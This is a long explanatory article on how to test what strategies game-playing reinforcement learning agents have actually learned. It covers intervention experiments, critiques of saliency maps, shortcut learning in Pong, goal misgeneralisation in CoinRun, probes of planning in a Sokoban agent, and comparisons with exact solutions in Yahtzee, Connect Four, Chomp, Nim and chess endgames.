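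An agent's own written notes can also cause it to miss a strategy. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased the note. A reinforcement learning agent can get stuck similarly if its early estimates are too low, as in the three-room game.

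## Testing whether an agent has learned the strategy it appears to use

Cloos and colleagues erased one agent's note about throwing blocks mid-jump and showed that the agent had relied on it. Reinforcement learning agents rarely have readable notes to erase, so an evaluator usually runs an intervention test by changing the game instead and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as it would if the agent were using the supposed strategy.

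Watching an agent play is not enough to identify its strategy, because different policies can produce the same play. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball. An agent can therefore return the ball by tracking the ball itself or by copying the height of the opponent's paddle. The two policies may look alike in the normal game, where the opponent always follows the ball, and would play differently only if it stopped.

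### A test for hunting ghosts

The claim that a Ms. Pac-Man agent "uses power pellets to hunt ghosts" is hard to refute as worded, because it also seems to fit an agent that eats a power pellet to save itself and then bumps into a blue ghost. It combines the claim that the agent chases ghosts because they are edible with the claim that it eats power pellets to make them edible. The first can be true without the second. The agent that van Seijen and colleagues built had a reason to chase edible ghosts, but none to eat a power pellet to make them edible.

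If the agent has learned to chase edible ghosts, putting one nearby should make it more likely to turn towards that ghost. To test this, the evaluator could save 200 positions in which the player has just eaten a power pellet and can go left or right, then make two copies of each, one with an edible ghost eight cells to the left and one with the ghost eight cells to the right. The player's position, the pellets, the other ghosts and the time left for hunting must be the same in both copies. If the agent sees the last four frames, the ghost must be in its new place in all of them, or it will seem to have jumped across the maze.

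The evaluator then runs the agent from every copy and counts its turns. The table shows invented results for two agents.

| | Turns left when the ghost is on the left | Turns left when the ghost is on the right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 140 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 40 points |
| Agent B | 120 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 2.5 points |

Agent A's choice depends on where the ghost is. Agent B goes left more often than right in both cases, perhaps because more pellets lie there. The 2.5-point difference between its two cases could easily be due to chance. This result would count against the claim that Agent B chases ghosts even if it ate many in normal play, because it could be eating the ones that happened to be in its way.

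The test of Agent A still needs a control, since the agent might turn towards any ghost. The evaluator should repeat the test with the same ghosts in the same places, but make the ghosts dangerous. A hunter should now turn away from them.

The planning claim is harder to test. If the evaluator disables the power pellet, so that the ghosts never turn blue, an agent that has stopped learning will still go for the pellet as it did before, because the screen looks the same until the pellet is eaten. To test the claim, the evaluator has to change something the agent can see, or train new agents with the pellet disabled.

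One visible change is to cage the ghosts, an option that Blüml and colleagues list for Ms. Pac-Man. An agent that eats power pellets to hunt ghosts then has a reason to save the pellet for later, while an agent that eats it only for the 50 points does not. But an agent that eats power pellets for safety might save it too. To separate hunting from self-defence, the evaluator could train new agents in a version where blue ghosts are harmless but can't be eaten. If these agents eat power pellets at the same moments as ordinary agents, safety is enough to explain the timing, and there is no evidence that agents eat power pellets in order to hunt.

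The evaluator should also repeat the test on agents trained separately from different random seeds. Testing one network on two hundred positions can show how that network behaves, but not what the training method usually produces. For example, only one of the Q∗bert agents found the bug.

The most common difficulty is changing one thing without changing others. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) borrow the term "fat-hand" for interventions that alter more than the experimenter intended. Their example is teleporting the player, which can also change its distance from every enemy. They distinguish these interventions from changes that preserve the relevant meaning, such as mirroring a symmetrical game left to right, and from distortions, which alter the pixels but not the state of the game.

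### Claims based on saliency maps

Many explanations of game-playing agents come from saliency maps instead of intervention tests. A saliency map is a heat map of the screen that shows which regions most affect the network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the screen.

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited the main saliency map methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims had further experimental support. One of the untested claims was about hunting in Ms. Pac-Man, where a map highlighted three edible ghosts while the player chased them. The map fits hunting, but it might have highlighted the same ghosts if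 the agent was only checking that its path was safe.

Simple experiments added a lot to three of the claims. Annasamy and Sycara, whose work Atrey and colleagues quote, suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. When they put an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training, it ignored the pellet and repeated its earlier moves. They also turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected from their images that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

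To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form:

{these objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}

The form separates what a saliency map shows from what the researcher infers. The map is evidence only for the part before the arrow.

### Moving the Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues applied this to the Breakout tunnel that Mnih and colleagues first reported. They trained an A2C agent, and in one frame its saliency map was intense around a gap in the bricks. The agent may have learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the gap should remain about as salient when it is moved.

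They tested this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that lets researchers set the state of the game directly. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left and, in another test, reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency pattern around the tunnel still changed. It depended at least partly on where things were on the screen, so it was not a response to tunnels in general.

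This refutes the argument that the saliency map shows a general ability to recognise and aim at tunnels. But the researchers measured saliency in the altered positions, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still use a tunnel in a new place. The result also provides little evidence about the 2015 agent, which learned by a different method. Even an agent that can dig only on one side of the wall has learned an unprogrammed strategy, though a narrower one than "aiming at tunnels" suggests.

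One way to test the agent's play is to start games with the gap in different places and count how often the ball goes through it in the next 20 returns. The test needs a control because the ball sometimes goes through a gap by chance, and this could be a program that returns every ball without aiming. If, wherever the gap is, the trained agent gets the ball through it more often than this program does, the agent is probably aiming. If it does so only when the gap is on one side, it has learned something about that side.

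### When the map and the play disagree

The same paper gives another reason not to judge play from a saliency map. In Amidar, the player must cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the on-screen score was often as salient as the player. Because Amidar is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to tell how far it had got along a familiar route.

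They changed only the displayed number, either fixing it at one value, resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, typically because it died early. A player who understood the game could have ignored the number, so the agent was relying on something irrelevant to the rules. The experiment doesn't prove that the agent used the score to track its progress through the game, since a strange number might disrupt the network in some other way.

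The saliency of the score hardly changed, even when the agent played much worse. Changes in reward and in the score's saliency were only weakly correlated, at 0.27 or less. So a change in the saliency map, like the one in Breakout, may not mean that the agent's play has changed.

A second Amidar study tested the idea that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for those nearby. The paper reports finding no such relationship, although its results for saliency maps made by blurring show a weak one in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the relationship was indistinguishable from zero for four of the five. Distance therefore did not seem to determine how salient enemies were. The researchers didn't test whether the agent was good at avoiding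 enemies.

### Pong agents that watch the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues trained Pong agents that scored highly and whose saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might hope. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle without changing how it moved, the agents could no longer catch the ball reliably. They also had trouble when the opponent was visible but stopped moving after each return.

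The researchers concluded that the agents had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. The opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. If both cues lead to the same returns, the training reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one. The map could not reveal the shortcut because it showed that the opponent's paddle mattered but not what the agent used it for. A good player also has reason to look at the opponent, to see where the opponent will have trouble returning a shot.

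Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem in another kind of agent, which bases its decisions on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. They removed the distance between the two paddles, so the agent had to rely on other information, such as the position of the ball. The resulting agents coped with the changed versions of Pong. Removing the suspected shortcut also removed the failure, which supports the explanation.

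Blüml and colleagues then tested agents on simplified versions of many Atari games. The agents had trained only on the normal games. Their scores often fell sharply, across several learning algorithms and network designs. Besides the Pong failures, Blüml and colleagues report that agents failed to cross a road when no cars were driving on it.

The size of the drop varied. With IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, the agent's Pong score fell only from 9 to 6 when the opponent became lazy, a small change on a scale from −21 to 21. Training on Pong therefore doesn't always make an agent depend strongly on the opponent's movements. But the agent's score of 9 in the normal game is well below the maximum, so the result doesn't show that it had learned to play well.

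The researchers gave the same games to people, who generally coped with the simplifications. The main text gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to an appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept the data from 128, so the results are probably based on 128 people.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar input

One objection to these tests is that a neural network may do badly on any screen unlike those it was trained on. An agent that has learned to track the ball might still play badly against a motionless opponent because the screen is unfamiliar, so a drop in its score would not show that it lacks the strategy.

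Blüml and colleagues answer that their changes make the games easier. Researchers more often test agents on harder versions, where people struggle too, so a lower score could simply reflect the difficulty. It is much harder to excuse an agent that does worse against a weaker opponent, especially when people do not. (Evaluators can also use relaxations, changes that are certain to make a situation no harder, to test whether play is optimal.)

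This reply addresses difficulty better than unfamiliarity. An easy game can still be unfamiliar to a network, while people come to the experiment with years of experience of balls, roads and other games. People's scores also fell when the researchers changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The players still knew how to eat pellets and avoid ghosts, but a new maze makes learned routes less useful. A drop in an agent's score after that change is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a strategy.

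The agent's errors are more informative than the number of points it loses. If a Pong agent copies the opponent's paddle, it should move to the height where the lazy opponent has stopped, even when the ball is heading elsewhere. If the agent tracks the ball and unfamiliar input is disrupting it, its misses should show no tendency to match the opponent's height. An evaluator can record the height of both paddles each time the agent misses and check which prediction fits.

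It also helps to test a second change that is just as unfamiliar to the agent but irrelevant to the suspected shortcut, such as a different background colour. If the agent still plays well with the new background but fails against the lazy opponent, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the failure. If it fails at both, the test shows only that its play is fragile.

Even without these checks, the Pong results refute the broad claim that the agents had learned to return the ball wherever it went, regardless of the opponent. The narrower claim, that an agent tracks the ball under normal conditions, could still be true despite the objection. But performance recovered after Delfosse and colleagues removed the suspected cue, which makes the narrower claim less likely, at least for the kind of agent they corrected.

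### Running past the coin

The objection is weaker when an agent still plays skilfully in the changed game but does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. Each level is different, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

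The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents that were merely confused by the new screens would be unlikely to do this. The researchers call this behaviour goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignored coins would still pick up many of them, because the coin may be directly in its path, so counting how often an agent gets the coin is not enough to tell whether it is looking for coins. As a control, Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often agents would have touched an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the coin somewhat less often than the control predicted, so it may have had a little influence on them.

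A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the count alone could be mistaken for evidence that an agent had partly learned the goal. A standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. According to the paper, it is plausible that the standard agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

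"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" would both explain this behaviour. To test which strategy the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it, whereas one heading right should keep going. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

PPO trains a policy together with an estimate of the return, and this agent's estimate was highest when the player was just in front of the wall. The researchers found no discernible difference between estimates with and without a visible coin. An evaluator who relied on these value estimates might have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, even though its policy took it straight through. Evaluators can use value estimates to decide what to test, but they still need to test the agent's behaviour.

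The obvious remedy is to avoid always placing the coin at the end of the level during training. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the changed levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The original agents could therefore have learned the intended goal, but their training levels gave them no reason to distinguish it from running right.

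A similar ambiguity can arise between two features of a single object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. If the designer had wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but it could not have learned from the reward whether shape or colour mattered.

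### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Some claims about strategies concern how an agent chooses its actions, not only which actions it chooses. An agent that "plans ahead" predicts the consequences of possible future actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. An agent with many good habits might make the same moves without planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible. The agent was "model-free", meaning nobody had given it a model of the game or a search procedure. But its network has a memory laid out like the grid, and it processes each position three times before the agent moves.

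The researchers expected a planning agent to track two things for every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these values from the network's activity at each square. These did far better than probes given only the board, so the network contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier couldn't easily get from the board.

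The researchers used the probes to draw the agent's apparent plan as arrows on the board, which tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first marked out a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was impossible. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of processing, its plans became better predictions of what it later did.

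Still, information in a network may have no effect on what the agent does. To test for an effect, Bush and colleagues changed the network's activity and left the game alone. Each probe has a set of weights, w, for each possible answer. Adding these weights to the activity g at one square pushes the network towards representing that answer:

g′ = g + w

They did this in levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers marked the squares on the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long route. The test succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels, the routes were for the player to walk, and in the other, they were for pushing a box.

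Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, the researchers repeated the changes with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers.

| Layer changed | Walking route: trained probe | Walking route: random probe | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
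| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes are an important control because they show that merely disturbing the network sometimes sends the agent the long way round. Their results also varied widely between probes. The strongest evidence is for box routes in the third layer, where the trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as the random ones. The first layer's result for box routes is much less convincing.

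The agent completes the long route even though the researchers had marked only its start. If the "never" marks simply repelled the agent from the short route without affecting any plan, that could explain why it avoids those squares, but it would explain less well how it completes the long route. In the examples they show, the arrows on squares they had not touched also changed to follow the new route.

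Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the agent saved at intervals over its first 50 million steps of training. When given extra time to think, the versions whose plans were easier to read solved more additional levels. This is only a correlation, since both might improve with training for separate reasons, but it is what one would expect if the agent used the extra time to improve its plans.

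The evidence that the agent forms and follows plans is stronger than the evidence that it evaluates them, which comes mainly from examples in which the agent appears to reject a bad route. The network's grid-shaped memory also suits Sokoban unusually well. The researchers found signs of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in an agent of the original design playing Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic game.

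## Measuring play against an exact solution

An agent may hunt ghosts or plan its pushes and still play far from optimally. To measure how far, an evaluator needs to know the best moves. For some games, the evaluator can use an oracle, a program that computes exactly which moves are best in any position.

### Solving a game backward

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move wins immediately. With three left, the player to move loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. With four or five, the player to move wins by leaving three. With six, the player to move loses again. Each answer follows from the answers for smaller heaps, so a program can start from the finished game and fill in every earlier position, a method called backward induction. If the game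 involves dice, the program averages over the possible rolls, as in the Bellman optimality equation.

Chess tablebases list the result of best play for every position with only a few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes how to compute them by starting with positions where the game is over, such as checkmates, and working back to the positions that lead to them. Chess as a whole has far too many positions for this method.

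Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a game weakly solved when a known strategy gets the best result from the starting position against any opponent, and strongly solved when the best move is known in every position that legal play can reach. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. A weak solution contains that move and a winning reply to whatever the opponent does, but it need not cover games in which the first player starts elsewhere.

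### Four measures of the difference

The most direct measure is the optimality gap, which compares the expected returns of the two policies. A gap of 10 points may be tiny in one game and huge in another, so evaluators often divide it by something. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested whether a language model could write optimal policies for small repeated games, and divided each gap by the most that a policy could gain over a very simple one:

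normalised gap = (V∗ − V) / (V∗ − V₀)

V is the expected return of the policy being tested, V∗ that of an optimal policy, and V₀ that of the best policy that always takes the same action. A value of 0 means optimal play, and a value of 1 means that the policy does no better than the single-action policy.

The other two measures evaluate individual moves. The match rate is the share of the agent's moves that the oracle counts as best, and the first mistake is the point in the game where the agent first chooses a move that the oracle doesn't count as best. Both measures need an oracle that counts every best move, since a position may have several. When Crayton asked the model to repair faulty policies, four of its repairs differed from the reference answer but were still optimal.

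These measures can disagree even in the three-room game. A policy that picks up the coin at the Gate, but would walk on from the Hall and open the chest in the Vault, matches the optimal policy in two of the three rooms. In play, however, it never leaves the Gate, so it matches on none of the decisions it actually makes, and it earns 4 where the optimal policy earns 8.1. An evaluator therefore has to say which positions a match rate covers.

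### The missing bonus in Yahtzee

Yahtzee is a dice game with 13 turns. On each turn the player rolls five dice, may reroll any of them up to twice, and then enters the result in one of 13 boxes, each of which can be used only once. Six of the boxes make up the upper section, with one box each for the total of the ones, the twos and so on up to the sixes. The player earns a 35-point bonus for scoring at least 63 points in the upper section, which is the total from three dice of each number.

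Dynamic programming, the general name for this kind of backward calculation, solved the one-player game in 1999. Optimal play averages 254.59 points. Pape trained several agents on the same game (*Yahtzee*, 2026). The best, an A2C agent trained on a million games, averaged 241.78 points over 100,000 test games, which is 12.81 points, or 5.0%, below the optimal score.

The figure of 241.78 is a mean, as Pape's table of results lists it, so it can be compared with an average. The paper's abstract calls it a median, but Yahtzee scores are whole numbers, so the median of 100,000 games must be a whole number or end in a half. The table also gives a standard deviation of 3,230.86, which must be the variance, since Yahtzee scores don't vary that widely. The standard deviation is then about 57 points, and the margin of error on the mean is about a third of a point. Luck in the test games can't explain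 the gap, but Pape mostly trained only one agent per configuration, and another training run might have produced a different score.

Most of the gap between the agent's average score and the optimal policy's comes from the bonus. The agent earned it in 24.93% of games, compared with 68.12% for the optimal policy. The table separates bonus points from the rest of each average score.

| | Optimal policy | A2C agent | Difference |
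|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bonus | 23.84 | 8.73 | 15.11 |
| Everything else | 230.75 | 233.05 | −2.30 |
| Total | 254.59 | 241.78 | 12.81 |

Missed bonuses account for more than the whole gap between the agent's score and the optimal policy's. The agent scored slightly higher on everything else, because the optimal policy gives up about 2 points elsewhere to gain 15 from the bonus. Suppose a player rolls four sixes and a three. The four-of-a-kind box scores the total of all five dice, 27 points, while the sixes box scores 24. Pape found that the agent tended to take the extra points from the fifth die when it should have used the roll to build towards the bonus.

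Discounting may have weakened the agent's incentive to pursue the 35-point bonus. Pape describes the game as undiscounted, but the listed settings for the A2C agent include a discount factor of 0.99. A game has 39 decisions, so a bonus received at the last decision is worth 0.99³⁸ × 35, or about 24 points, at the first. That is still far more than the points given up to earn it, so discounting probably isn't the main cause. An evaluator could check by solving the game again with a discount factor of 0.99 and counting how often the resulting optimal policy earns the bonus.

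Pape's explanation is that the agent had trouble with exploration and with credit assignment over a whole game. Estimating returns over longer stretches of play did not help much. A shaping reward based on the predicted upper-section score helped the agent learn the bonus faster, but the agent neglected the other boxes when this reward was too strong.

Agents with almost the same gap can play differently, as two of Pape's weaker agents did. After 250,000 games each, an A2C agent averaged 230.38 points and a PPO agent 230.20. The PPO agent earned the bonus more often, in 19.7% of games against 11.4%, but it rolled and scored a Yahtzee (five of a kind) less often, in 24.9% against 31.1%. Someone who wanted to improve these agents would need to work on different things in each.

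The best agent's gap looks larger or smaller depending on the baseline, too. Pape trained another agent to get the most from each turn, ignoring the rest of the game, and it averaged 201.48. Planning for the whole game can add up to 53.11 points to that average, and the best agent missed 12.81 of them, or 24%. The 5% figure uses a baseline of zero, but almost any sensible player scores well above zero.

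### Connect Four and Chomp

In games with opponents, a common measure is how many of an agent's moves match the exact solution. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses.

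Each type of agent played 60 full games against itself, spread over three training runs, and Kong and colleagues checked every move with a solver. They also tested the agents on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. A second type of agent also trained its network to predict the solver's best moves.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate in full games, standard | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
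| Match rate in full games, solver-trained | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Games without a mistake, standard | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Games without a mistake, solver-trained | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Match rate from random positions, standard | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Match rate from random positions, solver-trained | 76.8% | 100% | 82.9% |

The standard Connect Four agent had a match rate of 78.5%, but it typically made its first mistake by the second move. Solver-based training delayed the first mistake to about the sixth move. In Chomp, the standard agent chose a wrong opening move in all 60 games on both boards.

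The Connect Four solver gives a win a higher score the sooner it comes, and a loss a higher score the longer it takes, so a slower win or a quicker loss counts as a mistake. Kong and colleagues print the moves and solver scores of one game by the standard agent. The game lasted 39 moves, of which 31 (79%) matched the solver. Of the eight mistakes, five changed the result that best play would lead to, and three changed only how long the game would last. If only mistakes that changed the result are counted, the match rate is 87%. AlphaZero's training normally rewards a slow win as much as a quick one, so the agent had little incentive to optimize anything but the result.

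The same game shows why a match rate needs a baseline. At most two columns were open for the last eight moves, and only one was open for the last two, so any legal player would have matched the solver on those two. The important decisions came early. The first player's opening move turned a won game into a lost one, but that player still won because the opponent made worse mistakes later.

The Chomp and Connect Four figures can't be compared directly. In Chomp, the solver labels only positions that the player to move can win, since every move from a lost position loses. The Connect Four figures also include lost positions, where the right move is the one that delays the loss longest.

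#### A strategy the Chomp agent did find

On square Chomp boards the standard agent did much better. In the one game that Kong and colleagues print for each of the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the first player made a winning move whenever it had one. It opened by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves only the top row and the left column, both the same length. Whenever the opponent then shortened one, the agent shortened the other by the same amount, until the opponent had only the poisoned square left.

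This mirroring strategy wins every time, and nobody programmed it. It fails on a 9 × 10 board because the same opening leaves two arms of different lengths, and the opponent can make them equal. The agent therefore had to find a winning opening that follows no such simple pattern.

#### What solver-based training adds

The improvement from solver-based training suggests that the network could represent better play than it learned from self-play alone. Kong and colleagues think the ordinary training signal is too weak. They found that in the standard agent's Connect Four games, the player to move won from 14.4% of the positions the solver counted as lost, because the opponent failed to take advantage. If training games went the same way, the network learned from them that many lost positions were good.

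Solver-based training can't help in a game that nobody has solved, and the strategies it teaches are no longer unprogrammed, because they came from the solver. This training also didn't always produce general knowledge of the game. On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the solver-trained agent made no mistakes in 60 full games but got 6 of 35 random positions wrong. In full games it always made the right opening move, so it only saw positions that followed from that move.

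The training runs were also small. The Chomp agents learned from 7,000 games of self-play and the Connect Four agents from 14,000, whereas Ataraxos, the Stratego system, trained on 163 million. The results show that an AlphaZero-style agent can play plausibly while missing the best opening move, but not that it would still miss it with more training. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search either, so they can't fully separate a weak training signal from other causes.

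### Why Nim is hard to learn

Nim has a much simpler solution than Connect Four. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, a player writes the size of each heap in binary, as in the table for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
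| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A player wins by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights and ones columns are odd, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even. The opponent's next move must make at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They argue that such agents struggle because who wins depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even). Someone who sees most of a chess board can usually make a fair guess about who is ahead, but seeing all but one of the heaps in Nim gives no useful hint, because the hidden heap can turn a won position into a lost one. A network that has learned only part of the rule therefore gets almost no benefit from it. AlphaZero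 relies on its network and its search improving each other, and this mutual improvement has trouble getting started in Nim. Early self-play games also produce wrong results, and even a modest share of wrong labels can prevent a network from learning parity.

The results got much worse with more heaps. With five heaps, the network distinguished winning positions from losing ones with about 90% accuracy. With six heaps its accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, no better than guessing. In the seven-heap starting position, the agent's search failed to settle on any of the three winning moves even after 4 million simulations.

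Two control experiments help to locate the problem. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables containing a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the tables' preferred moves were right about twice as often as the network's, so part of the difficulty was how the network generalised between positions. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, which removes parity from the game, and the agent learned to play well within ten rounds of training. This comparison is less convincing because the best strategy in the new game is to take one counter at a time, which would be easy to learn in any case.

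Zhou and Riis leave open the possibility that AlphaZero-style agents could master Nim. Their network was fairly small and processed the heaps in order, although the order doesn't affect the game. They suggest that other designs might do better.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis use their results to distinguish two levels of skill. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, which corresponds to a weak solution of the game. An expert finds the best move in every position that can arise, which corresponds to a strong solution.

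One example is a Nim game with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. If there are 100 single counters, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. The players then take single counters in turn, so the first player gets the last one. An agent can become a champion by learning that one move. To become an expert, it must also learn what to do when the heap of two remains with any number of single counters, where the right move depends on whether that number is odd or even.

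The five-heap agent had this kind of uneven knowledge. In the starting position in the table, its network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. When Zhou and Riis reduced the heap of 7 to 5, the only winning move was to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, but the network gave taking 8 a probability of 97.4%. The search relied on those probabilities, so it rarely visited the winning move. The reported percentages work out to one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4 million.

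Zhou and Riis measured champion-level skill by the agent's Elo rating against earlier versions of itself. The rating rose steadily in Nim with five heaps and levelled off with seven. But they define a champion as a player that would get the best result against any opponent, and beating weaker versions of itself doesn't show that an agent would do this. Since Nim has an exact solution, a better test would be to start the agent in winning positions against a perfect opponent and count its wins.

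### Chess endings with and without search

Endgame tablebases make it possible to test for expert-level play in part of chess, a much harder game. A free tablebase now covers all positions with up to seven pieces, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. Anderson and colleagues used tablebases to study human players. They count a move as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They leave out lost positions because no move can make the result worse.

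Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used the same definition to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces, and included every position in which a wrong move could change the result. They compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one from much later. Each network chose moves without search and then with a search of 400 simulations per move. The table shows their combined results.

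| Endings | Positions | Network | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | weak | 568 | 13 |
| Three pieces | 54,031 | strong | 5 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20.6 million | weak | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Four pieces | 20.6 million | strong | 47,581 | 714 |

Search eliminated all five of the strong network's mistakes in the three-piece endings. It also eliminated all 252 mistakes across 2.4 million positions in the four-piece ending with a king and rook on each side. Over all the four-piece endings, search reduced the network's mistakes from about one position in 430 to one in 29,000.

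Evaluators may therefore greatly underestimate the program if they test only its network, or miss what the network has failed to learn if they test only the program. Grupen's *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) identified failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that its search hides. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reported that AlphaZero's preferred moves contradict its estimates of the result in many positions.

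Search can correct the network when its move probabilities are wrong but its position estimates are right, or the reverse. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, the network assigned a probability of 10.7% to a queen move that only draws and 9.7% to the winning move. But it rated the position after the winning move as much better, so the search switched to that move after a few simulations.

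A small search can also replace a right move with a wrong one. In another position, the network alone chose a winning pawn move, but it overrated the position after a king move that only draws. The search relied on those estimates and chose the king move even with 1,600 simulations. It settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700. More search does not always find the right move within a reasonable time. In a position from a game against Stockfish, another leading chess program, Zhou and Riis found that Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.

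The results also depend on which version of the network is tested. The strong network in the earlier study played king and queen against king perfectly without search, but Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested a different version and found 173 mistakes in won positions of that ending. Across endings with three to five pieces, their network made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. When they repeated the test in some of these endings with a search of up to 400 positions, the mistakes again fell sharply.

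A program that makes no mistakes by this definition might still fail to win. Haque and colleagues accept any move that keeps a win available, however slow, so a program could keep moving between won positions without getting closer to checkmate. The rules of chess allow a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues do not determine how often Leela would run into this rule. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's search has an optional term that favours shorter wins, using a prediction of how much of the game is left. An evaluator can have the program play out won positions against a tablebase that resists for as long as possible, and count how many the program wins.

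## Measuring play against the strongest possible opponent

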